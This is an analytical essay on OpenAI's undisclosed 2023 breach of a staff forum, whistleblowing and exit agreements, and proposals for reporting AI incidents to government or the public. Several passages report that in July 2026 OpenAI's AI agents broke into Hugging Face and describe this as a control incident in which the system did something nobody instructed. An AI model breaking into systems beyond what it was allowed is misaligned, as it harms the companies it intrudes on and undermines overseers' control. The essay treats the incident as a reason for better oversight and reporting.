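The board was an obvious place to turn for an employee who thought OpenAI's security was poor. Patel raised the possible defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the regular chain of command. But he also found it odd for HR to treat the board almost as an outside party, when its job was to see that OpenAI followed its mission. His objection seems right, because directors have a better claim than almost anyone to a memo listing their company's weaknesses, even if it is sensitive and managers may want few copies in circulation.

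The memo to the board matters more if directors could not rely on management for information. Fortune (2024) reports that Helen Toner, a board member until November 2023, accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and in some cases "outright lying" to it. She said the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched.

Toner had helped remove Altman and lost her board seat when he returned. A board-led investigation later cleared him over the events that led to his firing. The remarks Fortune quotes do not mention the breach, which OpenAI says it reported to the board. But if Toner was even partly right, the directors needed employees to tell them what managers left out, and a formal warning for doing so would have discouraged others from speaking up.

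In May 2024 the board set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to make recommendations. OpenAI (2024) lists Altman, the chief executive, among the four directors leading it. The board was now paying more attention to security, and the committee soon gained Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency. But the committee was less suited to hearing complaints about management, because Altman would be among the people hearing them.

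### Exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter

Former employees faced a different obstacle to speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to develop AGI responsibly, said its exit papers included a non-disparagement clause and that he would lose his vested equity (shares he had already earned) if he did not sign within 60 days. He refused, and OpenAI accepted his decision. After these terms became public that spring, OpenAI promised to change them.

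Such clauses may help explain why a breach that the whole staff knew about stayed out of the newspapers for so long. Someone who had signed one would have risked a lot of money by criticising how OpenAI handled the breach. It is hard to know how much difference this made, though, because current employees owed the company confidentiality anyway, and many may have agreed that the breach was minor.

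On 4 June 2024, the day of Aschenbrenner's interview, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They said employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They also argued that whistleblower laws were little help because those laws focus on illegal conduct. OpenAI's silence about the breach, which was lawful on the known facts, is a fair example of this gap.

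They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not use agreements to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity.
- Staff and former staff could report such concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would let them raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
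- Companies would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. Until an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees would remain free to go to the public.

An anonymous channel of this kind would have let employees who were worried in 2023 reach a regulator without having to change the executives' minds. It might also have spared Aschenbrenner the warning he received, though managers could probably have guessed that he wrote the memo, since he had already shown it to some of them.

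Responding to the letter, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Times that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. In the printed statement, she did not take a position on any of the four principles.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a more substantial reply, speaking for himself. He supported some kind of whistleblower protection but thought the letter would let safety staff reveal confidential material whenever they judged it right. He argued that leaks from leading AI companies could be dangerous in themselves, and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected leaks. This is a serious objection to the fourth principle, but it hardly applies to the ban on non-disparagement terms or the anonymous channel. It is also weaker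 for a security breach than for most secrets, because an employee can report that a breach happened without repeating anything the hacker read.

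## The case for telling the government and the case for telling the public

Some of OpenAI's critics wanted the company to report the 2023 breach to the government in confidence, and others wanted it to tell the public. A counterintelligence officer might want a company to tell the FBI about an intrusion but keep it out of the newspapers, while someone who trusts neither OpenAI nor the government may care only about publication.

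*OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* (2024), a statement by the Center for AI Policy, mixes the demand to tell the government with the demand to tell the public. The center, an advocacy group that urged Congress to require safe AI, published it eight days after the Times report. The statement complained that OpenAI had not informed the government, and concluded that the company could not be trusted "to own up to the consequences of their mistakes". It also wanted AI companies to "promptly disclose any breaches or vulnerabilities to the public". A private call to the FBI would have fully answered the complaint without meeting this second demand. The second demand is also too broad, because publishing a vulnerability before fixing it helps attackers.

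### What an agency can do that the victim cannot

A company investigating an intrusion mostly sees its own systems. If OpenAI's logs showed the hacker connecting from a particular internet address, the company would learn little about the hacker's identity from the address alone, since anyone can rent a server. But a government agency that had investigated other intrusions might recognise the address from an attack on another AI company or an earlier operation by a foreign intelligence service. The agency could then tell other companies what to look for without naming OpenAI. Finding no match would give some support to the executives' belief that the hacker acted alone.

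Disclosing the breach would have been more useful if someone was attacking several AI companies at once, because each victim that kept quiet would have made the pattern harder to see. In SC Media's *OpenAI breach in 2023 raises national security concerns*, Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security firm ImmuniWeb, said that state-backed groups and mercenaries were "aggressively targeting AI vendors", from start-ups to Google, and that there was a strong possibility the OpenAI intrusion was not the only one. Kolochenko sells security services and gave no examples, so this is an informed guess.

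The government also has its own reasons for wanting to know about breaches. The United States restricts exports to China to slow its progress in AI, and GZERO Media pointed out that Washington would have to rethink this if Beijing could take what it needed from badly defended companies. The news that a lone hacker had read a leading company's research discussions would have been useful to an official working on those controls in 2023.

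Officials may also set a lower bar for concern than executives do. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, said at a Silicon Valley event in June 2024 that the worst outcomes from AI deserved attention even if they were fairly unlikely. "If they are high-impact, then it is our responsibility to take them seriously," she said, as The Star reported. She was talking about AI in general, before the breach became public. But an official who shares her view would want to hear about an incident even if the company had judged it harmless, because the company could be wrong.

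### Who would report what to whom

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a detailed system for confidential reporting. The paper is about advanced AI in general, not OpenAI's breach. Two of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the lead author did his part of the work there, so the idea had some support inside the industry.

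The system sorts information by who should receive it:

| Information | Examples | Recipients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development and deployment | Training methods, data and computing power for current and planned models | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, dangerous abilities, incidents, and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) | Government, other developers in the system, independent experts |
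| Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, staff screening, and occasions when these failed | Government, other developers in the system, independent experts |

The division's main purpose is to let companies warn each other without giving away their research. An incident report would describe what went wrong but leave out the model's design and training. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed them, which gives each company a reason to join. The experts would come from universities and civil society and would need very good information security.

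Kolt and colleagues also argue that a government agency that receives reports should be able to protect sensitive material, understand it and act on it impartially. They suggest that different agencies might take different reports, so a cybersecurity agency could handle intrusions and a biosecurity agency evidence that a model helps people make pathogens.

They expect companies to worry about their secrets, their reputation, their legal exposure and whether competitors will report too. Several safeguards respond to these worries:

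- Reports that go to other developers and experts could omit the company's name. A trusted agency would see the name.
- A law could give companies a "safe harbor", meaning protection from legal liability that arises from taking part.
- Companies could pay money in at the start and get it back in stages as long as they reported in good faith.
- If reporting became compulsory, regulators could penalise careless or deliberate misreporting.

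This system might not have caught the 2023 breach. Its cybersecurity examples call for complete reports when outsiders get into model weights or "other training infrastructure", and by every published account the hacker reached neither. The entry on mitigations more broadly covers cases where security procedures did not work, which would seem to include a stranger reading the staff forum. But a company that wanted to stay quiet could read the list narrowly. The list was evidently written with the theft of models in mind more than the theft of conversations, which is a significant gap if algorithmic secrets are as valuable as Aschenbrenner believed.

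### A legal duty with a 24-hour deadline

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, proposes a compulsory version in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). He calls a sector "security-critical" if it poses extreme risks to national security, and counts four: civilian nuclear power, aviation, life-sciences research that others could misuse, and the development of the most advanced AI. He argues that the worst case in each could kill at least thousands of people in a short time. He accepts that the AI systems available in March 2025 did not appear to pose much danger, but expects later ones to be dangerous if their abilities keep growing as fast.

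His proposal works in three steps:

1. **Before release.** The developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose a threat to national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in the document counts as an incident.
2. **After an incident.** The developer notifies a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. A short form covers what led up to it, its effects and what the developer has done so far. If necessary, the agency coordinates an emergency response.
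3. **After the emergency.** The agency can investigate the cause, with access to documents and to the AI system. It can then order every relevant developer to improve its security.

The deadline resembles existing ones. US laboratories must report within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours depending on how serious the event is. Ortega admits that a company may still have a poor understanding of an incident after a day, which is why the first notice requires so little information.

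Ortega's definition of an incident has the practical advantage that a company largely decides what to report before anything has gone wrong, when nobody has a particular embarrassment to hide. But it also gives companies an incentive to claim as little as possible, because a company that makes no claims has nothing to report. Ortega recognises this and suggests that the agency review each document before release to make sure it contains the essential claims.

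The comparison with other sectors is less convincing for stolen knowledge, because nobody can recall messages that a hacker has already copied. US authorities could close the airspace on 11 September 2001, and officials can evacuate a town near a damaged reactor. Quick notice of a theft still helps to catch the thief and warn other targets, but it can't contain the harm in the way Ortega's examples suggest.

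Ortega's proposal would probably not have covered OpenAI's breach either. He limits it to incidents caused by publicly released AI systems, whereas in 2023 a person broke in and read employees' messages. His examples of national security claims are about what people can do with a released system. A company could in principle also claim that outsiders cannot obtain the methods behind its model, and the breach would have weakened that claim. Ortega's reporting procedure is easier to apply to a break-in than his definition of an incident is.

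By the autumn of 2026 the US government was asking for something similar. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, then put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a way for companies to report breaches and hacks to federal officials. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says the task force called such reporting a national security duty, but that the government had not said how it would check compliance or punish companies that failed to report.

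### Whether the government can be trusted with the reports

A government archive of AI companies' security failures would be an attractive target for spies, and the Chinese attack on federal networks through Microsoft's systems makes this a realistic worry. Kolt and colleagues recognize the risk of interception and say companies should send reports securely, and only to agencies that can protect them. In a case like OpenAI's, a simpler solution is to limit what the report contains. The company could have told the FBI how the hacker got in and roughly what the hacker read, without sending copies of the messages. A spy who stole that report would have learned about a flaw that OpenAI says it fixed.

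Agencies may also do nothing with the information they receive. Kolt and colleagues say that governments still have to develop the abilities needed to use it, which will take time and talent. Two of them worked at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Two years later, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* made the related criticism that existing rules do not reliably lead to independent investigations. In one of its examples, from July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules did not require anyone outside OpenAI to investigate.

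In 2023 this objection would have been strong for a report about a model's ability to design weapons, because few officials could have assessed it. It is weaker for the forum breach, which the FBI could have handled as an ordinary hacking case. Agents could have traced the hacker's connections without help, though they would have needed help to judge how valuable the research discussions were.

Companies have better reason to fear that reports will lead to government control, because Ortega openly wants them to. Under his proposal, one company's incident could lead to binding orders for the whole industry. He says the changes should be proportionate to the threat but doesn't say who would decide that. The safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues suggest would not help much, since it protects a company from liability for what it reports, not from new rules.

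Supporters can reply that dangerous industries ought to be regulated this way, and that a company should not be able to avoid new rules by hiding a serious weakness. That is fair, but it will not persuade companies to disclose incidents voluntarily. It also does not describe OpenAI's choice in April 2023, because the FBI could have investigated the hacker, but a report to it would not have given anyone the power to redesign OpenAI's security.

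If OpenAI had reported the breach only to the FBI, in confidence, the public would still have had to trust the judgement of both OpenAI and the FBI, without knowing that either had made a decision about it.

### What outsiders cannot judge without the failures

AI companies regularly tell the public that they take safety and security seriously, but outsiders can test such claims only if they hear about security failures. Mitch Ashley, a technology adviser at the analyst firm Futurum Group, made a similar argument in July 2024, saying that AI could not be transparent unless companies like OpenAI were open about their own security.

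Sam Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, about a month after OpenAI executives had told staff about the breach. According to a letter that Warren and Trahan (2024) later sent him, he called regulation essential and said it was vital for AI companies to meet appropriate safety requirements. In July, OpenAI and other leading companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Unless OpenAI had informed them privately, which no one has reported, the senators and officials weighed these assurances without knowing that a hacker had breached the company earlier that year. They might have asked more about security if they had known.

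Other companies can also learn from an incident. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, now runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. After the Hugging Face intrusion, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted her calling for far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". She held this view before her quarrel with Altman. Kolt and colleagues quote a 2021 report in which she and Zachary Arnold wrote, "To make AI safer, we need to know when and how it fails."

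Some evidence suggests that publicizing one incident helps other companies find similar ones. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face intrusion became known, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The news apparently led people to look for a problem they had missed, which is probably the best practical argument for public disclosure. A confidential warning from an agency might have had the same effect, but only on the companies the agency thought to warn. Unlike the 2023 breach, the Hugging Face intrusion was also a control incident, in which the AI system itself did something nobody had instructed it to do. An announcement in 2023 that a hacker had read a staff forum would have taught other companies less, unless OpenAI had also explained how the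 hacker got in.

Ordinary users have a weaker claim to be told, since they could have done little with the news. But a law firm or hospital deciding whether to send confidential material through OpenAI's products could have asked how the intruder got in and whether the same flaw affected customer systems, and waited for an answer before signing a contract.

### Whether silence costs more trust than the breach

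Eric O'Neill warned in InformationWeek that people forgive a breach more easily than its concealment. Jack Berkowitz, chief data officer at the security firm Securiti AI, likewise said in July 2024 that OpenAI should have reported the breach even though it had no obligation to, and that companies with a record of poor transparency attract a lot of attention from regulators.

This is plausible but hard to verify, because we only observe the concealed breaches that someone later exposes. A company that successfully hides an intrusion loses no trust. Steve Benton, an executive at the security firm Anomali, said that other breaches were almost certainly going undisclosed, because companies that want to protect their brand disclose only what they have to. If he is right, many executives have concluded that their companies are better off staying silent.

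But OpenAI's executives were in an unusually poor position to make that bet. They had told the whole staff, and some employees were already worried about security, so the executives should have expected the story to get out eventually. O'Neill's advice was therefore probably sound for OpenAI even as a matter of self-interest. It may not be for a company where five people know about a breach, and in that case the argument for disclosure has to rest on what the company owes others.

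### What members of Congress asked in 2024

US Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024. They cited the Times report on the breach twice, along with reports about rushed safety testing and restrictive exit agreements. They noted that OpenAI was now working with national security agencies and wrote that the public had to be able to trust its systems.

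Two of their twelve questions bear on the breach. In one, the senators asked how employees could raise concerns about cybersecurity and whether any had done so. In the other, they asked what OpenAI was doing to prevent criminals or foreign adversaries from stealing its models, research or intellectual property. They did not ask who the hacker was, what the hacker took or why OpenAI had not told law enforcement. This is surprising, given that they had learned about the breach from a newspaper. The letter shows that the breach worried them as a security failure, but it is little evidence that they objected to OpenAI's silence.

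The Center for AI Policy's *US Senators Demand AI Safety Disclosure From OpenAI* (2024) welcomed the letter the next day, but Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, mostly discussed the claims about rushed testing. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied to the senators on 31 July. NDTV reported that he assured them the company used "rigorous safety protocols at every stage" and that staff had ways to raise concerns. One was an anonymous hotline that OpenAI said it had introduced in March 2024, almost a year after the all-hands meeting.

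Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan followed up on 8 August. They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether OpenAI had punished anyone for using it, but they did not mention the breach. A month after the Times article, Congress was paying more attention to whether OpenAI's employees could speak up than to what the company should have disclosed.

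Lawmakers were blunter in 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 10 August, members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for the logs of what its agents had done. On 2 September, Representative Greg Casar told Altman that the company's reply was "insufficient" because OpenAI had still not released the logs. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, were more conciliatory and asked how to make AI companies' testing transparent enough "to engender public trust". The dispute over the logs shows that disclosing an incident can leave the main question open, because the company chooses which facts to include and outsiders may need records to check them.

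### Whether publicity helps the wrong people

Once the company has fixed the flaw, the usual objection that public reports help attackers is much weaker. Some risk may remain, since a report that a staff forum contained valuable research would encourage others to try to get into similar forums. But capable spies presumably already knew that employees discuss their work online.

The objection that publicity rewards companies for looking less closely is harder to answer. Suppose two companies each suffer three intrusions a year. One keeps good logs and detects all three, while the other detects none. If both publish everything they know, the more careful company will look less secure. Kolt and colleagues raise a version of this problem, warning that an obligation to disclose safety test results might discourage some developers from testing rigorously.

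A disclosure law that applied to every company would stop one from staying silent while a rival disclosed, but companies can't report intrusions they never noticed. Regulators could require companies to keep proper logs and let independent auditors inspect them. Regulators could also judge companies by how quickly they detect and fix problems instead of by how many they report. Aviation deals with a related problem by protecting people who report near misses.

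Supporters of disclosure can also reply that a company takes a risk by not looking for incidents, because someone else may find them first. GovAI notes that the public heard about recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that AI agents had broken into, as well as from AI developers. This reply works for incidents that affect someone outside the company, but not for the 2023 breach, where the victim was OpenAI and the only other person certain to know was the hacker. If OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion, the public might never have heard of it. The objection remains fairly strong for breaches of this kind, and it favors confidential reports, which do less damage to the reputation of a company that looks carefully.

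### What each position would have asked of OpenAI in April 2023

Neither Ortega nor Kolt and colleagues wrote instructions for OpenAI's breach, and the critics of 2024 were rather vague about what the company should have published. But their arguments imply fairly definite requests:

| | Confidential report | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Whom to tell** | The FBI, and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which could warn other AI companies | Everyone, through a post on OpenAI's website |
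| **By when** | Within 24 hours of discovery, on Ortega's standard, and in any case before the all-hands meeting | Soon after fixing the flaw, and ideally before the White House commitments in July |
| **What to include** | How the hacker got in, the dates, technical traces such as internet addresses, the subjects of the messages the hacker read, and the evidence that the hacker was a private individual | That an outsider had read internal research discussions, when it happened, which systems were unaffected, whether OpenAI had told the police, and, after the repair, the type of flaw |
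| **What to leave out** | The research itself, unless investigators needed it to judge the damage | The research and its subjects, and anything that would help to repeat the intrusion |

The FBI is the obvious agency to tell because the intrusion was probably a crime. Kolt and colleagues name the US AI Safety Institute as an important recipient of AI companies' reports, but it did not exist until later in 2023.

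The 24-hour deadline is stricter than anything the law then required of OpenAI, and nobody has published the date on which the company discovered the breach. The all-hands meeting is easier to defend as a deadline. By then, executives knew enough to brief the entire staff, so they could also have filled in a short form for the FBI. Reporting the breach would have had little downside for OpenAI beyond the risk of a public trial.

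The best benchmark for the public statement is OpenAI's own handling of the ChatGPT bug, which it explained within four days. Disclosing an intrusion can reasonably take longer, because the company has to make sure the hacker is out. A few weeks after the repair would have been a sensible target, and two or three paragraphs would have been enough.

OpenAI could have told both the government and the public, and the order would have mattered. If it had called the FBI first, agents might have asked it to delay the announcement while they looked for the hacker. Supporters of public disclosure can accept a delay if it has an end date. Investigations can take years, and an open-ended delay would have left the public unaware of the breach, as it was until July 2024.

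## Whether a company can judge who broke in and what was lost

OpenAI's executives did not disclose the 2023 breach outside the company because of two judgements that outsiders could not check. They believed the hacker was a private individual with "no known ties" to any foreign state, and they thought the loss did not concern outsiders because it included nothing about customers or partners. OpenAI could judge what was lost much better than it could judge who broke in. Its researchers knew what was on the forum and which ideas were new, but the victim of a hack usually has to infer who did it from a few traces.

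### How investigators work out who broke in

Hackers can rent servers in almost any country and copy other people's tools, so investigators look for several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion. In one well-documented case, hackers began reading email accounts that Microsoft hosted for senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, in May 2023, weeks after OpenAI's all-hands meeting. The Cyber Safety Review Board was a public-private panel that studied major cyber incidents for the US government. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains why investigators linked the hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to China.

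| Kind of evidence | What investigators had in the Microsoft case | Who could see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure: the servers an intruder works from | Servers the group began using in May 2023, and a seized server that revealed one more compromised account | Microsoft could see connections in its logs, but seizing a server generally takes legal powers |
| Tools and technique | Forged login tokens, and an unusual knowledge of identity systems | Microsoft, the FBI and CISA |
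| Behaviour | Officials who dealt with China as targets, and earlier interest in people connected to Taiwan and the Uyghurs | Microsoft, which hosted the victims' email and had followed the group for some time |
| Intelligence from other cases | FBI details about the group's targets and methods, and a link to a 2009 hack of Google | The FBI, and Google from its own past |

Microsoft had unusually good visibility for a private company, but much of the evidence still came from elsewhere. OpenAI had far less evidence in early 2023. As far as anyone has reported, it had only its own records of the intrusion and no help from any agency. It could have learned little about who the hacker was from their behaviour, since a curious hobbyist, a thief looking for something to sell and a spy might all read the same research discussions.

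### Why "no known ties" is weaker than "no ties"

When an investigation finds no link to a government, the value of that result depends on how likely the investigation was to find an existing link. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five hackers who break into AI companies works for a state. If an investigation would expose 90% of those links, finding nothing cuts the chance of a state link from 20% to about 2%. If it would expose 30%, the chance falls only to about 15%. A company working alone from its own logs is probably closer to the second case, because hackers who work for governments try to hide it.

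The label "private individual" is also of limited use, because a hacker who seems to fit it may be working for a state. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker whom it linked to a break-in at its own network, and a Sichuan cybersecurity company that it linked to intrusions into US telecommunications networks. The Treasury's statement, carried in Homeland Security News Wire's *Treasury Sanctions Company, Hacker Associated with Salt Typhoon*, describes Yin as affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security and lists three other Chinese companies that the Treasury had recently penalised over hacking. No court has tested these government accusations. But if they are right, someone employed by an ordinary-looking firm can be doing a state's work, and a victim that knew only the person's name and employer could easily miss it.

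OpenAI may have had firmer evidence than the phrase suggests, but it has never said so.

### Microsoft's mistaken account of its own breach

Microsoft also published a wrong explanation of the email breach and left it uncorrected for six months. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the tokens that let users into their accounts. Anyone with such a key can forge valid tokens. The 2016 key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let the hackers use it to get into business and government accounts too.

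The State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to notice the breach. It detected odd activity on 15 June 2023 and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft initially assumed that the hackers had used stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took ten days to discover the forged tokens. It then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers could have got the key.

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft wrote in a blog post that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had no evidence that any crash dump contained the key. Microsoft realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate and admitted this to the board in November, but it did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. When the review ended, Microsoft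 still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key, or whether they had taken others.

Microsoft seems to have identified the hackers correctly. In July it publicly described them as a China-based group, and the review board did not dispute this. But Microsoft was wrong about how they got in, which made the loss harder to judge, because a company that doesn't know how hackers obtained one key can't be sure what else they reached. Microsoft gave the start date as 15 May, but it normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, and the review board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier.

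OpenAI's statement that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" is the same kind of claim as Microsoft's post of September 2023. An outside panel questioned Microsoft and found the error in its post, but no outsider is known to have examined OpenAI's account. The OpenAI breach was presumably much simpler, though, and one inaccurate post does not show that companies usually misjudge their breaches.

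### What one hacker's success implies about China

Some OpenAI employees reasoned that if a lone hacker could get in, China could too. RAND, a US research organisation, has a classification of attackers that helps to show how far this inference goes. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published it in 2024 in a report on protecting model weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says that the authors identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimated how feasible each was for different attackers. The attackers fall into five tiers:

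1. amateurs
2. professionals looking for an easy opportunity
3. organised criminals and malicious insiders
4. leading state agencies on routine operations
5. the most capable state agencies on their top-priority operations

Five security levels match the tiers, so a company at level 3 should be able to stop most attackers up to the third tier.

If the executives were right about the hacker, he or she probably belonged to one of the two lowest tiers. In that case, the forum was probably below security level 2, and perhaps below level 1, though a lucky attacker sometimes gets past decent defences. Anyone in the higher tiers could presumably have entered too. That supports the employees' claim about OpenAI's defences, at least for the systems the hacker reached.

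The breach does not show that China had broken into OpenAI's systems. Whether a state broke in depends on its interest in OpenAI at the time as well as on the company's defences, and the breach is no evidence about that interest. At most, weak defences make an earlier, unnoticed intrusion somewhat more likely.

OpenAI could not rule out a more skilled intruder just because it had not detected one. SecurityWeek noted in 2024 that advanced attackers can copy a model's weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never find out. Messages can be copied the same way. Catching an intruder who was probably not very skilled is little evidence that OpenAI would have caught a better one.

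### What methods are worth compared with weights

Aschenbrenner valued algorithmic secrets highly because, as he explained in his interview with Patel, he thought AI progress came from better methods as well as larger computing clusters. Anyone with enough money can try to build a cluster, but the methods determine how much the owner gets out of it. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. He said early OpenAI research found that RLHF improved users' ratings about as much as making the model 100 times larger.

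*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses the same example and extends the 2024 framework from weights to methods. A rival that had stolen RLHF before its inventors published it could have used the method to improve every language model it trained from then on, though the theft alone would not have given it a working model. Stolen weights give a thief one model that gradually goes out of date. The RAND team concludes that some methods are in certain respects more valuable than any single model.

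That conclusion depends heavily on who the thief is. Anyone with enough computing power to run a model can use its stolen weights almost immediately, but a training method is of little use to someone who cannot train a large model. So OpenAI's assessment of the loss depended partly on who it thought the intruder was. The loss was small if the hacker acted alone and kept the messages, but they could have been valuable to a well-equipped laboratory if the hacker sold them to one.

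### A worked example

The RAND report cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a year, that is a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, usually rounded to threefold. Suppose a rival is one year behind OpenAI in its methods and would need 30,000 chips running for three months to match one of OpenAI's models. If it stole the whole year's progress, it could match the model in the same time with 10,000 chips.

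No thief is likely to get everything. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, and the thief obtains a share *s* of a year's progress (measured in proportional gains, so that two halves multiply to the whole), the rival needs 1/*g*^*s* of the original computing power:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Thief gets all of a year's progress | Thief gets half | Thief gets a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
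| Twofold | 50% | 71% | 93% |
| Threefold | 33% | 58% | 90% |
| Fivefold | 20% | 45% | 85% |

The yearly gain is quite uncertain. The eight-month figure comes from language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, so it averages over a long period that included some exceptional breakthroughs and does not directly measure any later year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and others, on the falling cost of running AI models, to support a gain of roughly threefold. The 2025 and 2026 publications give similar numbers, which is somewhat encouraging, but the RAND team relied on other people's estimates rather than making its own. The table's range of twofold to fivefold is a rough allowance for error.

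For the 2023 breach, though, how much the thief obtained matters more than the exact rate. Whichever rate is right, the rival saves between 7% and 15% of its computing power if the thief obtained a tenth of a year's progress, and at least half if the thief obtained the full year's.

### How much a staff forum gives away

The hacker probably got much less than a year's progress. Some of any year's gains come from published research, which rivals can already read. Employees on a forum also tend to discuss problems in fragments, and a reader without the code, data or background may not be able to reproduce what they describe. A training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many to post in a chat message. The material has also aged, and even a complete account of GPT-4's training would be of little use to a leading laboratory today.

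But some of the best ideas in AI are very short. The RAND report gives the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and similar systems. Participants in a workshop for the study said such a short idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The team found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal. A forum thread that clearly explained one such idea could have been worth more than months of ordinary messages.

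OpenAI's researchers were the best people to judge whether the forum contained anything of this kind. If they reviewed everything the hacker had opened and found only routine discussion, the executives had good grounds for thinking the loss was minor. But if OpenAI's logs were incomplete, as Microsoft's were, nobody could have been certain what the hacker had read. The researchers could also judge only what was new to OpenAI, not what Chinese laboratories still lacked. US intelligence agencies might have known something about that.

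### What has changed since June 2024

In June 2024, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic played down the danger of its latest model being stolen, but she was less sure about the future. Asked whether it could speed something up for a bad actor later on, she said, "Maybe. It is really speculative," The Star reported. She had decent evidence for playing down the danger at the time, because studies by several companies, including Anthropic, had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines.

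Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting weights, was already more worried about future models. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, he called it "eminently plausible" that AI models would have significant national security importance within two years. He was roughly right. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and a stolen copy of a model that can do this would be a weapon in a way no 2024 model was. Amodei's remark therefore fairly reflects how the industry saw the danger when the breach became public, but it is a poor guide to what a theft would mean now.

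Google's threat intelligence team found in a September 2026 report that hackers with various motives were increasingly targeting AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

This means a company can no longer rely on the reasoning used in 2023. An executive who learned today that an outsider had read the research forum would have to assume the material might help someone build a system with dangerous abilities. That doesn't make the 2023 breach worse in hindsight, because the hacker took discussions from the GPT-4 period.

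### What is proven about theft for China

Employees had reason to fear Chinese espionage. In the 2009 campaign called Operation Aurora, hackers in China stole intellectual property from Google and attacked more than two dozen other companies. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google was the only victim that both confirmed the attack and publicly blamed China. But this was long before today's AI companies existed, and the public evidence that the Chinese state has stolen from one of them is much weaker.

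The US government's broadest accusation concerns the outputs that models give users, not a break-in or secrets taken from inside a company. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of collecting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from US models for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The firms allegedly used the same services as paying customers, with proxies to get around the US companies' location restrictions. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. China rejected the accusation, and no court has ruled on it.

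The best-tested case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, who appears to be the indicted man Aschenbrenner mentioned on the podcast. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, while pursuing business in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While in China pitching his own start-up, he had an intern use his Google badge so he would seem to be at the office.

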